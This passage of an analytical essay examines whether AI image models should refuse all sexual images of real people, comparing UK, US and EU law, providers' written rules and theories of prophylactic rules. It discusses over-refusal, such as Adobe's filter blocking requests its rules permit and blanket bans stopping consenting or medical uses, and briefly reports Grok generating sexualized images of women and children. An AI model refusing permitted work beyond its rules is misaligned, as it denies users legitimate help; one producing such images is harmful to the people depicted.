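# Refusing all sexual images of real people: a precautionary rule for AI image models

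## What the law asks about a sexual image of a real person

Image models are AI systems that produce or edit pictures from written instructions, often starting from a photograph the user supplies. Sexualized imagery, in the broad sense, shows someone nude, in a sexual act or posed sexually. Some companies that offer image models practise categorical refusal, which means they decline every request for such imagery of a real person, regardless of consent, purpose or audience. The laws of England and Wales, the United States and the European Union are mostly narrower than this policy, and for images of adults they depend heavily on whether the person shown agreed.

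Both the laws and the company rules target non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means intimate images of an identifiable adult, real or AI-made, that are produced or shared without that adult's consent. A common way to make it is nudification, which uses software to alter a picture of a clothed real person so that they appear undressed. This takes little effort. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes software that provides the first few pictures free in return for an email address, and notes that almost any portrait on the internet can serve as the source. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, cites a figure of more than 40 million unique monthly visitors to nudification websites. It compares the legal definitions in England and Wales and the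 United States with what current technical methods can establish.

### One request and the facts behind it

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a real person to an image model, asks for a nude version, and says she agreed to it. Whether the result is lawful depends on who she is, whether she is an adult, whether she consented, what the user wants the image for, and whether anyone will share it.

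The system has very little of this information, because it sees only the photograph and the user's request. The photograph makes it likely that the subject is a real person, although the picture could itself be AI-made. Unless she is famous or the user names her, the system cannot tell who she is, or whether she is the user, the user's partner, a colleague or a stranger. It can estimate her age from her appearance, but with an error that matters most for people close to eighteen. For consent and purpose, it has only the user's word, and the user may not mention purpose at all. It also cannot know whether the picture will be shared, since a user who honestly means to keep it private may later post it after a quarrel.

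Even when a user is honest, "she agreed" doesn't specify what she agreed to. She may have agreed to the original photograph, to some other edit of it, or to a nude image on the condition that nobody else would see it. The law often distinguishes between these.

Age comes first among the legal elements because it can make consent irrelevant. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is never consensual, as Mai and colleagues point out, and some legal definitions cover pictures of children who do not exist. In England and Wales it is illegal to create, possess or distribute CSAM, and the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic AI images as "pseudo-photographs". In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to wholly synthetic pictures, except for obscene ones and those that show an identifiable real child. Congress rewrote the federal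 statute around obscenity the following year. Consent carries no weight under any of these laws if the person in the photograph turns out to be seventeen. A system that fulfils a request for a sexual image of a real person therefore has to rely on its guess about the person's age before it can consider consent.

### England and Wales

The Sexual Offences Act 2003 contains the main offences concerning adults, and Parliament has amended it three times since 2023. The Online Safety Act 2023 added offences of sharing intimate images and threatening to share them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added section 66I, which covers the tools used to create them.

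When someone shares a sexual image, it matters legally whether the depicted person consented and whether the sharer reasonably believed that they did. A test of reasonable belief depends on whether the accused held that belief and had adequate grounds for it, given the information they had. The user in the example might have a long exchange of messages in which the woman asks for the picture, or might have no evidence at all. In either case, the image model has only one sentence from an interested party, so it is badly placed to judge whether the user's belief is reasonable.

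The creation offence matters more for an image model because it applies even if nobody else sees the image. A user in Manchester who obtains the nude version without the woman's consent and shows it to nobody may already have committed an offence, and the model's output is the image that the offence covers. As Mai and colleagues read it, the law treats real and synthetic images alike, so it does not help the user that the body in the picture is invented.

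The company's own legal position is different. Section 66I concerns a "purported intimate image generator", and Mai and colleagues classify the offences on generators in England and Wales as depending on the intent behind the tool. On that reading, the section covers software built to make such images but not a general-purpose image model that is merely capable of making them. Proving intent may be hard. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions to draw on in England and Wales or in the United States, and they expect that courts may have to rely on context: where a model circulated, how its maker advertised it, and which prompts and filenames were on a seized device.

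The Online Safety Act also places duties on search services and on services where users encounter one another's content. NCII is a priority offence under that Act, so these services must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it and reasonable steps to remove it once they know of it. In the example, those duties bear on what happens if the user posts the picture, much more than on whether the model should make it.

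### United States federal law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute NCII, but not to create or possess it. Under this statute, the user in the example commits no offence by obtaining or keeping the nude version, even if "she agreed" is a lie. The user would commit an offence by distributing it without her consent.

The Act also requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The duty helps people who know that an image of them is circulating, but it does not stop a model from producing one.

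No federal offence covers the makers of the tools, and state laws vary. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 concerns systems developed or distributed with the sole intent of producing abusive imagery, a condition few general-purpose models could meet. Minnesota's HF 1606 applies based on what a service does, whatever its purpose. A company that serves the whole country with one model therefore faces a federal statute under which requesting an image is not an offence until somebody distributes it, and state statutes under which generating the image may be unlawful.

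### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in regulating the system itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added new prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026.

The prohibition on NCII covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without consent. This is much narrower than sexualized imagery in general. Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble, lists the intimate parts and excludes partial nudity that does not reveal them, so a realistic picture of a politician in a bikini is not covered. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies are not covered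 either, which leaves room for much satire. "Realistic" means that the face, voice or body is depicted credibly, so a credible depiction of a nude politician is still realistic if the setting is the moon. Edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as a new background, do not count as manipulation.

The law defines consent strictly, requiring the person to give "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". The phrase "for that generation or manipulation" matters most for the example because it ties consent to the particular image. *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) explains that making a photograph public is not consent to a different, sexual image made from it, and that labelling the result as fiction does not supply the missing consent. Agreeing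 to pose for the original photograph would not be enough either, because that agreement does not cover the sexual image.

A provider, meaning the company that places the system on the market or puts it into service, can breach the prohibition in two ways.

- **Intended purpose.** The system exists to generate or manipulate the prohibited material. A typical nudification app belongs here.
- **Foreseeable output without adequate safeguards.** The system's design, training or capabilities make the prohibited output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", nobody needs to modify the system significantly to get it, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

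The second route concerns general-purpose image models. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, had argued in April that the problem went well beyond apps advertising that they can undress people, and that general-purpose AI was making such images significantly easier to produce. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting uses, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. These count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must take into account foreseeable attempts to get round them, which would include rewording a refused request.

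A provider with good safeguards does not breach the prohibition merely because one determined user defeats them, but it must respond once it learns of the problem. This is much less demanding than strict liability, under which the provider would be legally responsible for the outcome regardless of its knowledge, intent or care.

The regulation does not require providers to refuse sexual images of consenting adults. Under recital 12, systems whose purpose is intimate imagery are even expected to have means for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent", which implies that some such systems may lawfully operate. But the provider of a general-purpose generator that accepted "she agreed" at face value would be in a weak position. The generator would produce a prohibited image every time the claim was false, and the provider could hardly call that unforeseeable. The provider needs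 a safeguard that either tells true claims from false ones or blocks both. Categorical refusal, which blocks both, is a plausible way to comply and probably the cheapest, but the regulation does not single it out.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the prohibitions apply. Stakeholders can comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, so the guidance may still change. The regulation still sets the binding test for general-purpose generators, which is whether the safeguards are reasonable for that system and adequate in practice.

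According to the same press release, fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of total worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the prohibitions, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.

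Unlike providers, users, whom the AI Act calls deployers, are covered by the ban only if their purpose is to generate the forbidden material, so accidental output does not breach it. An older exclusion, Article 2(10) in the text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also exempts individuals engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity from the Act's obligations on deployers. If the user in the example wants the picture for private reasons, the Act probably does not apply to that user, though the company behind the model remains fully bound. National criminal law may still apply to the user, but AlgorithmWatch found that the rules on digital sexualized violence varied widely between member states.

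The EU's legislators treated these limits as part of the case for the ban. In Recital 14, they accept that the prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defend them as "closely tailored". They cite the restriction to realistic depictions of identifiable people, the exclusion of images made with consent, and the requirement that general-purpose providers take only reasonable and adequate measures. A company's categorical refusal can be much wider than the EU ban. It drops the exclusion for consent and, if it extends to cartoons or suggestive poses, the restriction to realistic intimate imagery as well. A private rule does not, however, need the same justification as a law.

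### Who counts as identifiable

An identifiable real person is an actual person whom a viewer could recognise from an image or from information shown with it. This element matters because if a nude image depicts no real person, there is no depicted person who could withhold consent. Mai and colleagues treat it as part of the offence. In their account, investigators who find an AI-generated intimate image must establish that its subject is real before they can call it non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

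They also found that no agreed technical test exists. Existing guidance does not specify how closely an output must resemble a person, which features may be used to identify someone, or whether an automated tool must reach the same decisions as a human investigator.

How hard it is to tell whether an image shows an identifiable person depends on how the image was made. When software swaps a face into a picture or repaints part of a photograph, the result may contain a real person's likeness. The request in the example is of this kind, and the woman is almost certainly identifiable if her face stays in the picture. Identifiability is harder to judge when an image is generated from a text description. One study that Mai and colleagues discuss examined six face recognition systems and found that a similarity threshold could match synthetic faces to real faces in the training data across all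 the datasets. When people inspected the matches, they found that some contained no visible face, and they disagreed about whether the faces in others were alike. Other research has found that human judgments of identity differ from the scores software computes, although that work used faces made with older techniques.

Besides faces, forensic examiners use tattoos, skin marks, and vein and knuckle patterns to identify people, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested these as identifiers in synthetic images. If the head is cropped out of a picture, a former partner might still recognize the person when no one else would.

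Blocking a list of famous faces would solve little of this. Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudification on the forum 4chan in which people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. A provider can build a filter that recognises film stars, but it has no comparable record of a user's classmates, and trying to assemble one would alarm many people. Captions also cause problems, because a viewer may recognise the subject from information shown with the image. A user can generate a picture of a vaguely familiar woman without giving the system a name to check, then post it with a neighbour's name underneath.

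### The provisions side by side

| Jurisdiction and law | Act covered | Role of consent and intent |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2023 | Sharing an intimate image, or threatening to | Consent matters, and so does what the sharer reasonably believed about it |
| England and Wales: same Act, as amended in 2025 | Creating an intimate image | Creation without consent is enough; nobody has to share the image |
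| England and Wales: same Act, as amended in 2026 | Intimate image generators | Depends on the intent behind the tool |
| United States, federal: TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 | Distribution | Distribution must lack consent; creation and possession are outside the Act |
| European Union: AI Act, duties of providers | Placing a system on the market or putting it into service | Consent must be explicit and specific to the image; liability follows from intended purpose, or from foreseeable output without adequate safeguards |
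| European Union: AI Act, duties of deployers | Using a system | Same definition of consent; the user's purpose must be to make the prohibited material; purely personal use is probably outside the Act |

### Rules that are wider than the wrong

A prophylactic rule forbids more than the wrong it is meant to prevent, because that wrong is hard to detect case by case. Categorical refusal is one such rule. The wrong is making a sexual image of someone without their consent, but the system cannot detect consent, so the company forbids all sexual images of real people.

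Such a rule can be both over-inclusive, forbidding harmless cases, and under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. If the woman in the photograph agreed, or is the user herself, a refusal blocks an image that the EU prohibition would permit. On the other hand, a company that refuses only images of people its software recognises would refuse a request about an actress but accept one about a schoolteacher. Almost any rule about nudity may also allow a fully clothed picture made to humiliate a colleague.

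The alternative is case-by-case assessment, in which the system decides each request using the available information about consent, intent and context. A law-following AI, meaning one designed to refuse illegal actions even when the people directing it ask for them, would seem to need this kind of assessment. Given the photograph and the words "she agreed", it would have to establish which country's law applies, whether the woman is over eighteen, what exactly she agreed to and, under US federal law, what the user will do with the picture afterwards.

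## What image-model providers forbid, in their own words

The major image-model providers have different written rules on sexual images of real people. The common claim that they avoid these questions by banning such images outright describes what most users will run into better than it describes the rules themselves. Some rules single out real people and mention no exception for consent, while others forbid only images made without consent. Many are general bans on sexual content, which also cover real people, and several companies combine a general ban with a clause about consent.

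### Rules that single out real people

SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now offers Grok, the chatbot and image generator that xAI built, according to the company's *Terms of Service*. In its acceptable use policy of 14 August 2026, SpaceXSI (2026) forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", along with any other alteration of someone's image or likeness that puts them in an intimate or sexual context. A separate item bans pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. Neither item has an exception for consent, so on a plain reading, an explicit picture of the user's wife breaks the policy even if she asked for it. An explicit picture of an invented adult does not obviously break the policy, because it does not ban sexual content as such.

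Midjourney's undated *Community Guidelines* require all content to be safe for work. They forbid nudity, sexualized imagery and people in showers, and they apply to private and deleted images as well as public ones. In its rules for the Editor, a tool for altering existing pictures, the company promises "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualized images of real people. Midjourney already bans all adult content, regardless of consent, so this rule raises the penalty for sexualizing real people but doesn't ban anything new.

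### Rules that turn on consent

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". Another clause forbids using someone's likeness without their consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A woman who asks ChatGPT for a nude version of her own photograph breaks neither clause, and the policies contain no general ban on sexual content involving adults. OpenAI's written rules are among the more permissive of any large provider's.

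Microsoft's *Policies* for consumer services similarly forbid sharing or creating "sexually intimate images of someone without their permission", including photorealistic images made with AI. Its separate code of conduct for businesses that build on its AI services (version 2.0, dated 1 April 2025) forbids content featuring "non-consensual intimate activity". The phrase is odd because it refers to consent to the activity shown, not to the picture. A fabricated image of two real people having consensual sex might therefore fall outside this rule, although the code's general ban on sexual content would still cover the image.

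Black Forest Labs develops open-weight image models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Its *Usage Policy* forbids realistic sexual depictions of a real person without that person's "verified, documented, and informed consent", and this also applies to modified versions of the models. Luma AI's *Content Policy*, which covers an image and video generation platform, likewise requires explicit, freely given and documented consent. These are the most demanding consent clauses, but it is unclear who verifies the consent. Under Black Forest Labs' *Website and FLUX Terms of Service*, users who generate a picture of an identifiable person guarantee that they have that person's consent. The company can hold users responsible if the guarantee is false, but it has not checked whether the consent exists.

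Under its Adult Sexual Exploitation policy, which governs posts on its platforms, Meta looks for signals that the person shown did not consent. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned a decision to leave one post up and recommended that Meta count AI-generated sexualized impersonation of a real person as a signal. If Meta adopted this, its rule would still be based on consent, but moderators would start with evidence that the person had not consented.

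### General bans on sexual content

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) forbids content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery and, in a separate clause, sexually explicit content such as material made for pornography or sexual gratification. The second clause applies even to a consenting couple. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presents this wording as a simplification that changed neither the company's policies nor their enforcement.

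Microsoft's code for businesses bans erotic and pornographic content and anything "sexually suggestive". On some consumer services, Microsoft also bans any image that depicts or implies nudity. In guidelines updated on 15 May, Adobe (2026) tells users not to create "pornographic material or explicit nudity". Adobe has no clause about sexual images of real people, only a general rule against violating others' privacy rights.

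A general ban on explicit images reveals little about a company's view of consent, and it protects real people only as long as the company wants to stay out of pornography. If Adobe allowed explicit nudity, the privacy clause would be the main protection left for an adult who never agreed to be shown that way.

| Provider and date of rule | What the rule forbids | Role of consent |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Undressing real people or putting their likeness in an intimate or sexual context | No exception stated |
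| Midjourney, undated | Nudity and sexualized imagery of anyone, with stricter action over real people in the Editor | None |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Non-consensual intimate content | Decisive |
| Microsoft, consumer services | Sexually intimate images of someone without permission | Decisive |
| Microsoft, business customers, April 2025 | Erotic, explicit or suggestive content of any kind | None under the general ban |
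| Google, December 2024 | NCII, and separately all sexually explicit content | None under the general ban |
| Adobe, May 2026 | Pornography and explicit nudity | None |
| Black Forest Labs | Realistic sexual depictions of real people | Verified and documented consent lifts the ban |

### xAI's differing accounts of its rule

The ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" was already in xAI's acceptable use policy of 26 June 2026, also without an exception. Yet in the court complaint it filed in July, xAI described its rule as one about consent. xAI's help page *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), published in May, likewise prohibits intimate depictions of an identifiable individual "without that person's consent".

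The policy's structure partly explains this. In the August version, the wording about undressing is one of several examples of a broader prohibition on using the service in ways that violate someone's privacy or right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's identity). People who agree to a use of their image usually have no such complaint, so a lawyer can read consent as relevant to the undressing example even though it never mentions consent.

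The neighbouring wording makes that narrower reading harder to accept. The next item forbids "deceptively impersonating a real person", so the drafters added a qualification where they wanted one. But Microsoft's code for businesses forbids simulating the image of politicians "even with their consent", and SpaceXSI could have used a similar phrase if it wanted its ban to apply even with consent. An ordinary user would read SpaceXSI's clause as a flat ban, and that is the better reading, but the text leaves room for the narrower one.

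The help page also differs in purpose, because it explains how to get an image removed. It sets a deadline for removal of 48 hours after a valid request, the same limit as in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Consent is a workable test for these requests because the person reporting the image is usually the person in it and knows whether she agreed.

X gave another description of the technical restriction in January 2026, when it announced that Grok would stop generating images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal", according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). As described, the restriction depends on the user's location, whereas the acceptable use policy applies everywhere. So a user who undresses a photograph of herself could break the policy as written, comply with it as xAI described it in court, and find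 that Grok blocks the image in one country but not in another.

### Where a refusal can occur

Whatever a policy forbids, a system can refuse only at the points where it examines something. These are broadly the written request, the uploaded photograph and the finished image.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks before and after an image is generated. A language model first checks the request and refuses it if it appears to violate policy. A separate monitoring model then examines the text and any uploaded picture, both separately and together, since a harmless portrait and the word "undress" are a problem only in combination. The monitor also checks the result before the user sees it, which can catch a nude image produced by an innocent-looking request.

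The checks OpenAI describes can detect a person in an uploaded photograph, a request for nudity, and nudity in the output. When a user uploads a woman's photograph and writes that she agreed, none of these checks contacts her, identifies her or examines evidence of her consent.

A provider with a consent clause either blocks all sexual images of real people, which turns the clause into a categorical refusal, or accepts the user's word, as Black Forest Labs does through the guarantee in its terms. If the model's weights are open, the provider may be unable to block anything, because people who run the model on their own computers can leave out the developer's checks.

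Providers don't turn every consent rule into a flat refusal. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without "explicit consent". Taken literally, this would require a user to get consent from everyone in a wedding photograph before brightening it. A provider can trust users to follow such a rule when the edit is harmless, but it has much more reason to act on a suspicion that consent is missing when the edit would produce a nude.

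Automatic filters can also allow what a provider's written rules forbid, or block what they allow. Midjourney warns that an input may break its rules even if the filter lets it through. In *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI User Guidelines*, a thread on Adobe's own forum, one participant complained in October 2025 about a refusal after mentioning the US president. A volunteer expert replied that Firefly, Adobe's image generator, has a built-in safeguard against likenesses of real people, living or dead. Adobe's guidelines contain no such ban. A forum thread is weak evidence of how a product works, but the complaint is consistent with a filter that blocks more than the written rule forbids.

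Some enforcement comes after the fact. According to Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company combines automated systems with human review, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, and lets users appeal.

### What developers say the models should do

System cards, in which developers describe a model's safeguards and tests, can state a rule differently from the terms that users accept. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual imagery of real people, and says such images violate its usage policies. The card does not limit this to images made without consent, although the usage policies do. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the card for the previous model from April 2026, has the same broad statement. In both cards, OpenAI seems to treat sexual deepfakes as non-consensual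 by definition, or at least as something to block in every case.

OpenAI also tested its checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, a forbidden image would have reached the user in 0.52% of attempts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 1.04% with its sister model Flare, and 2.07% with ChatGPT Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with a test set of as few as 193 prompts, which would mean one, two and four images. None of the differences was statistically significant.

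The figures are encouraging about explicit images in general, but OpenAI does not report sexual images of real people separately. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people also appear in a mixed category that includes religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, where the failure rate was 1.64% for Sunburst and 1.53% for Flare. OpenAI gives no figure for lawful requests that the same checks refuse.

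A model specification is a developer's statement of how its models should behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's specification banned only one kind of content in all circumstances, sexual content involving minors. It classed erotica as sensitive content, which the assistant could produce in appropriate contexts. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* quotes OpenAI's guidance as of June 2026, which says the assistant "should not generate erotica". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* adds that there are exceptions for contexts such as science. The woman who wants a nude version of her own photograph has not broken the usage policies, but ChatGPT is supposed to decline erotica regardless of who appears in it.

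### Adult modes

In February 2025, TechYes reported that OpenAI was exploring whether to allow adult content in appropriate contexts while keeping strict bans on deepfakes and revenge porn. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT that October. OpenAI delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One practical reason, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), was that the system meant to keep minors out misjudged users' ages more than 10% of the time.

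OpenAI's scrapped adult chatbot mode would not have produced sexual images of anyone. Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* describes a text service for age-verified adults that would have kept the restrictions on explicit images, audio and video. Verifying the user's age would not have shown who was in an uploaded photograph or whether that person had consented.

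Among the large providers compared here, SpaceXSI comes closest to allowing adult imagery while excluding real people. Its policy prohibits sexualizing children and sexual uses of real people's likenesses but has no rule against explicit pictures of fictional adults. On paper, an adult mode for images can therefore keep the exclusion for real people. Enforcing that exclusion requires software that can tell a real face from an invented one, which a provider that blocks all explicit images does not need.

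### Cases the wording leaves open

Swimwear is the most common borderline case. When xAI restricted Grok in January 2026, after users had made sexualized images of women and children with it, the company promised to prevent "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This could mean editing a photograph of someone already wearing a bikini, or editing a photograph to put someone in one. SpaceXSI's current policy does not mention swimwear, and a beach picture is not necessarily an "intimate or sexual context". Adobe's ban on explicit nudity would not cover a bikini, but Microsoft's ban on suggestive content might, depending on the pose.

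The rules also differ on drawings. Black Forest Labs' clause restricts only realistic depictions, so it doesn't cover a crude nude cartoon of a prime minister. SpaceXSI's wording covers a person's "likeness", which surely includes a recognisable caricature, but it is less clear whether a satirical nude counts as sexual or pornographic. Google could allow the cartoon under its artistic exception, but only at its discretion.

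The dead cannot consent to a new image, so a rule about consent could either forbid every such image or no longer apply. Black Forest Labs requires documented consent, which suggests that it forbids these images unless the person left permission. SpaceXSI's clause depends partly on privacy and publicity rights, which survive death in some places but not in others. Google evidently considered whether its rules should cover the dead, since its clause on deceptive impersonation mentions people "living or dead", but its clause on NCII does not.

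It can be hard to decide whom a lookalike image shows. An adult performer who resembles a famous actress might consent to an image that most viewers would take to be the actress. The terms "real person" and "likeness" do not specify how close a resemblance has to be, and Mai and colleagues found no agreed technical test for it. Filtering names is easier but does not address resemblance. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026), which governs its stock-image marketplace, bars the names of known people from prompts, titles and keywords for AI-generated submissions. A contributor who describes the actress's face without naming her complies with that part of the policy.

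A sexual story about a real politician contains no image, so it is not NCII. But OpenAI forbids non-consensual intimate "content", which could include text, and Google's ban on explicit material is not limited to images. SpaceXSI's ban on altering a real person's image or likeness is much harder to apply to a story. Its clause on depicting likenesses pornographically fits better, if a written description counts as a likeness.

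Rules without exceptions can block legitimate medical images. A surgeon might want to show a patient how her chest could look after reconstruction, using her own photograph, with her written consent. Google allows for scientific and educational exceptions, and Microsoft's consumer rules mention science and research. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, though a clinic would have to ask. Adobe's ban on explicit nudity has no medical exception, and SpaceXSI's ban on "undressing" real people, read literally, would cover the surgeon's request even with the patient's consent.

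## The case for refusing every request

Defenders of refusing every request concede that some refusals are mistakes, because the person depicted did agree. But they argue that the system cannot identify those cases, and that wrongly making an image does far more damage than wrongly refusing one. Much of the argument comes from legal theorists, who have long debated when a rule should forbid more than the wrong it is meant to prevent.

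### Rules that misfire

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and does not cover bears. It is a rule in Schauer's sense if the staff apply it even when doing so does not serve its purpose; otherwise it is only a rule of thumb.

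People have a reason to follow a rule even in cases it gets wrong, because people who decide case by case also make mistakes. Schauer would compare the errors on both sides by multiplying how often each kind occurs by the harm it does. A rule is worth having when its predictable errors do less harm than the errors people would make if they could depart from it. One of his examples is a police officer who wants to record a suspect's conversations without the court order the law requires. The officer may be right that this suspect is dangerous and that the recording would do no harm. Schauer is still reluctant to let the officer decide, because officers who judge badly would also have the power to make exceptions.

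An image model is in a similar position. It might correctly judge that one user is telling the truth about his wife, but if it could act on such judgments, it would also act on its wrong ones. Defenders of refusing every request can therefore admit that a particular refusal was unjustified and still support the rule.

Schauer says that the comparison of errors will not always favour the rule, and he has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate official error. He also thinks the value of rules depends on a division of labour, and that they have little or no role when the same decision-maker writes and applies them. A company and its model do divide the work, since the model handles millions of requests that no policy writer reads. But the company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. Schauer's argument therefore gives the model a reason not to invent exceptions, but leaves open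 whether the company should write some.

### Deciding in advance

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use because somebody has to decide what it requires each time. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

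A popular image model receives requests very frequently, and a standard such as "refuse unless the person consented" would require an inquiry into each one. The model is also less able to conduct one than the courts Kaplow discusses, which decide after the event and have witnesses and time to hear them. The model has to decide within seconds, before the image exists.

Kaplow separates the question of when to decide what a law requires from the question of how detailed the law should be. His analysis therefore favours settling the policy in advance, but it does not favour a policy without exceptions. A company could write a detailed rule beforehand, with exceptions for surgeons and for adults who prove that they are the person in the photograph.

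The analysis in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) fits image models better. When only the regulated party knows how much it would cost to comply, standards create openings for strategic behaviour that rules avoid. An image model's user has private information about consent rather than costs, but likewise has a reason to misreport it if the outcome depends on that information.

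### Police warnings and price-fixing

In the United States, police must tell a suspect in custody about the right to silence and the right to a lawyer before questioning. If they don't, prosecutors cannot use the answers in their main case. The Supreme Court created this requirement in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) to protect the constitutional right against compelled self-incrimination. It is the best-known prophylactic rule in American law, and Caminker (2001) describes such rules as seeming to "overprotect" the rights they serve. The rule excludes a confession made without the warnings even if the suspect gave it freely.

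Critics have accused the Court of inventing a rule that the Constitution does not contain. Strauss (1988), in *The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules*, replies that constitutional law is full of such rules. In the legal scholar Rosenthal's summary of the argument, courts often adopt a prophylactic rule when the risk of a violation is high enough. Strauss compares this to the free-speech doctrine against regulating speech by its content, which guards against officials who dislike an idea and hide their motive. Rosenthal finds the comparison contestable, since those speech rules may not be prophylactic. Even so, the problem of hidden motives closely resembles the one an image model faces, because a user who wants to humiliate a colleague will not admit it.

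*Miranda* is a weaker model for categorical refusal than it first appears. It requires police to warn suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them, but suspects can then waive those rights and be questioned. A similar rule for image models would require a consent procedure, whereas categorical refusal would be like a ban on questioning anyone in custody.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also set conditions on protective rules of this kind. In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), a hospital worker, after his acquittal, sued a sheriff's deputy for questioning him without giving the *Miranda* warnings. He lost because breaking a protective rule does not in itself violate the right behind it. The majority repeated that such a rule "applies only where its benefits outweigh its costs", and that the warnings might become unnecessary if lawmakers adopted other procedures that worked at least as well.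 A company that defends its policy as a protective rule takes on the same conditions, so its case would weaken if somebody built a reliable way to check consent.

Antitrust law, which protects competition, is a closer parallel because its flat prohibitions actually forbid the conduct. Courts judge most agreements between businesses by the "rule of reason", a full inquiry into their effects. But some kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal *per se*, and courts will not consider arguments that a particular agreement did some good. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). Two associations of doctors had agreed on maximum fees and argued that the limits saved patients millions of dollars. The Court answered that full inquiries are long and expensive, and that judges often lack the expertise to predict what a business practice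 will do. It accepted that a flat rule would strike down some reasonable agreements but, quoting an earlier case, said these were "not sufficiently common or important to justify the time and expense" of identifying them.

The U.S. Supreme Court later became stricter about when this reasoning applies. In *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007), a maker of leather goods had stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold its products below the suggested price. The majority abandoned a *per se* rule from 1911 against minimum resale prices. It held that such a rule requires considerable experience with the practice and confidence that courts would condemn it in all or almost all instances, and that administrative convenience alone is not enough to justify one.

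No image provider can show that almost all requests for sexual images of real people lack consent, so categorical refusal would probably fail the *Leegin* test. But there are good reasons not to hold a company to that test. Leegin faced a judgment of almost $4 million under the old rule, while a refused user only goes without a picture. Courts can also fall back on a full inquiry into each case, though it is expensive, whereas an image model has no way to investigate consent, however much its owner spends on computing.

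### A threshold for refusing

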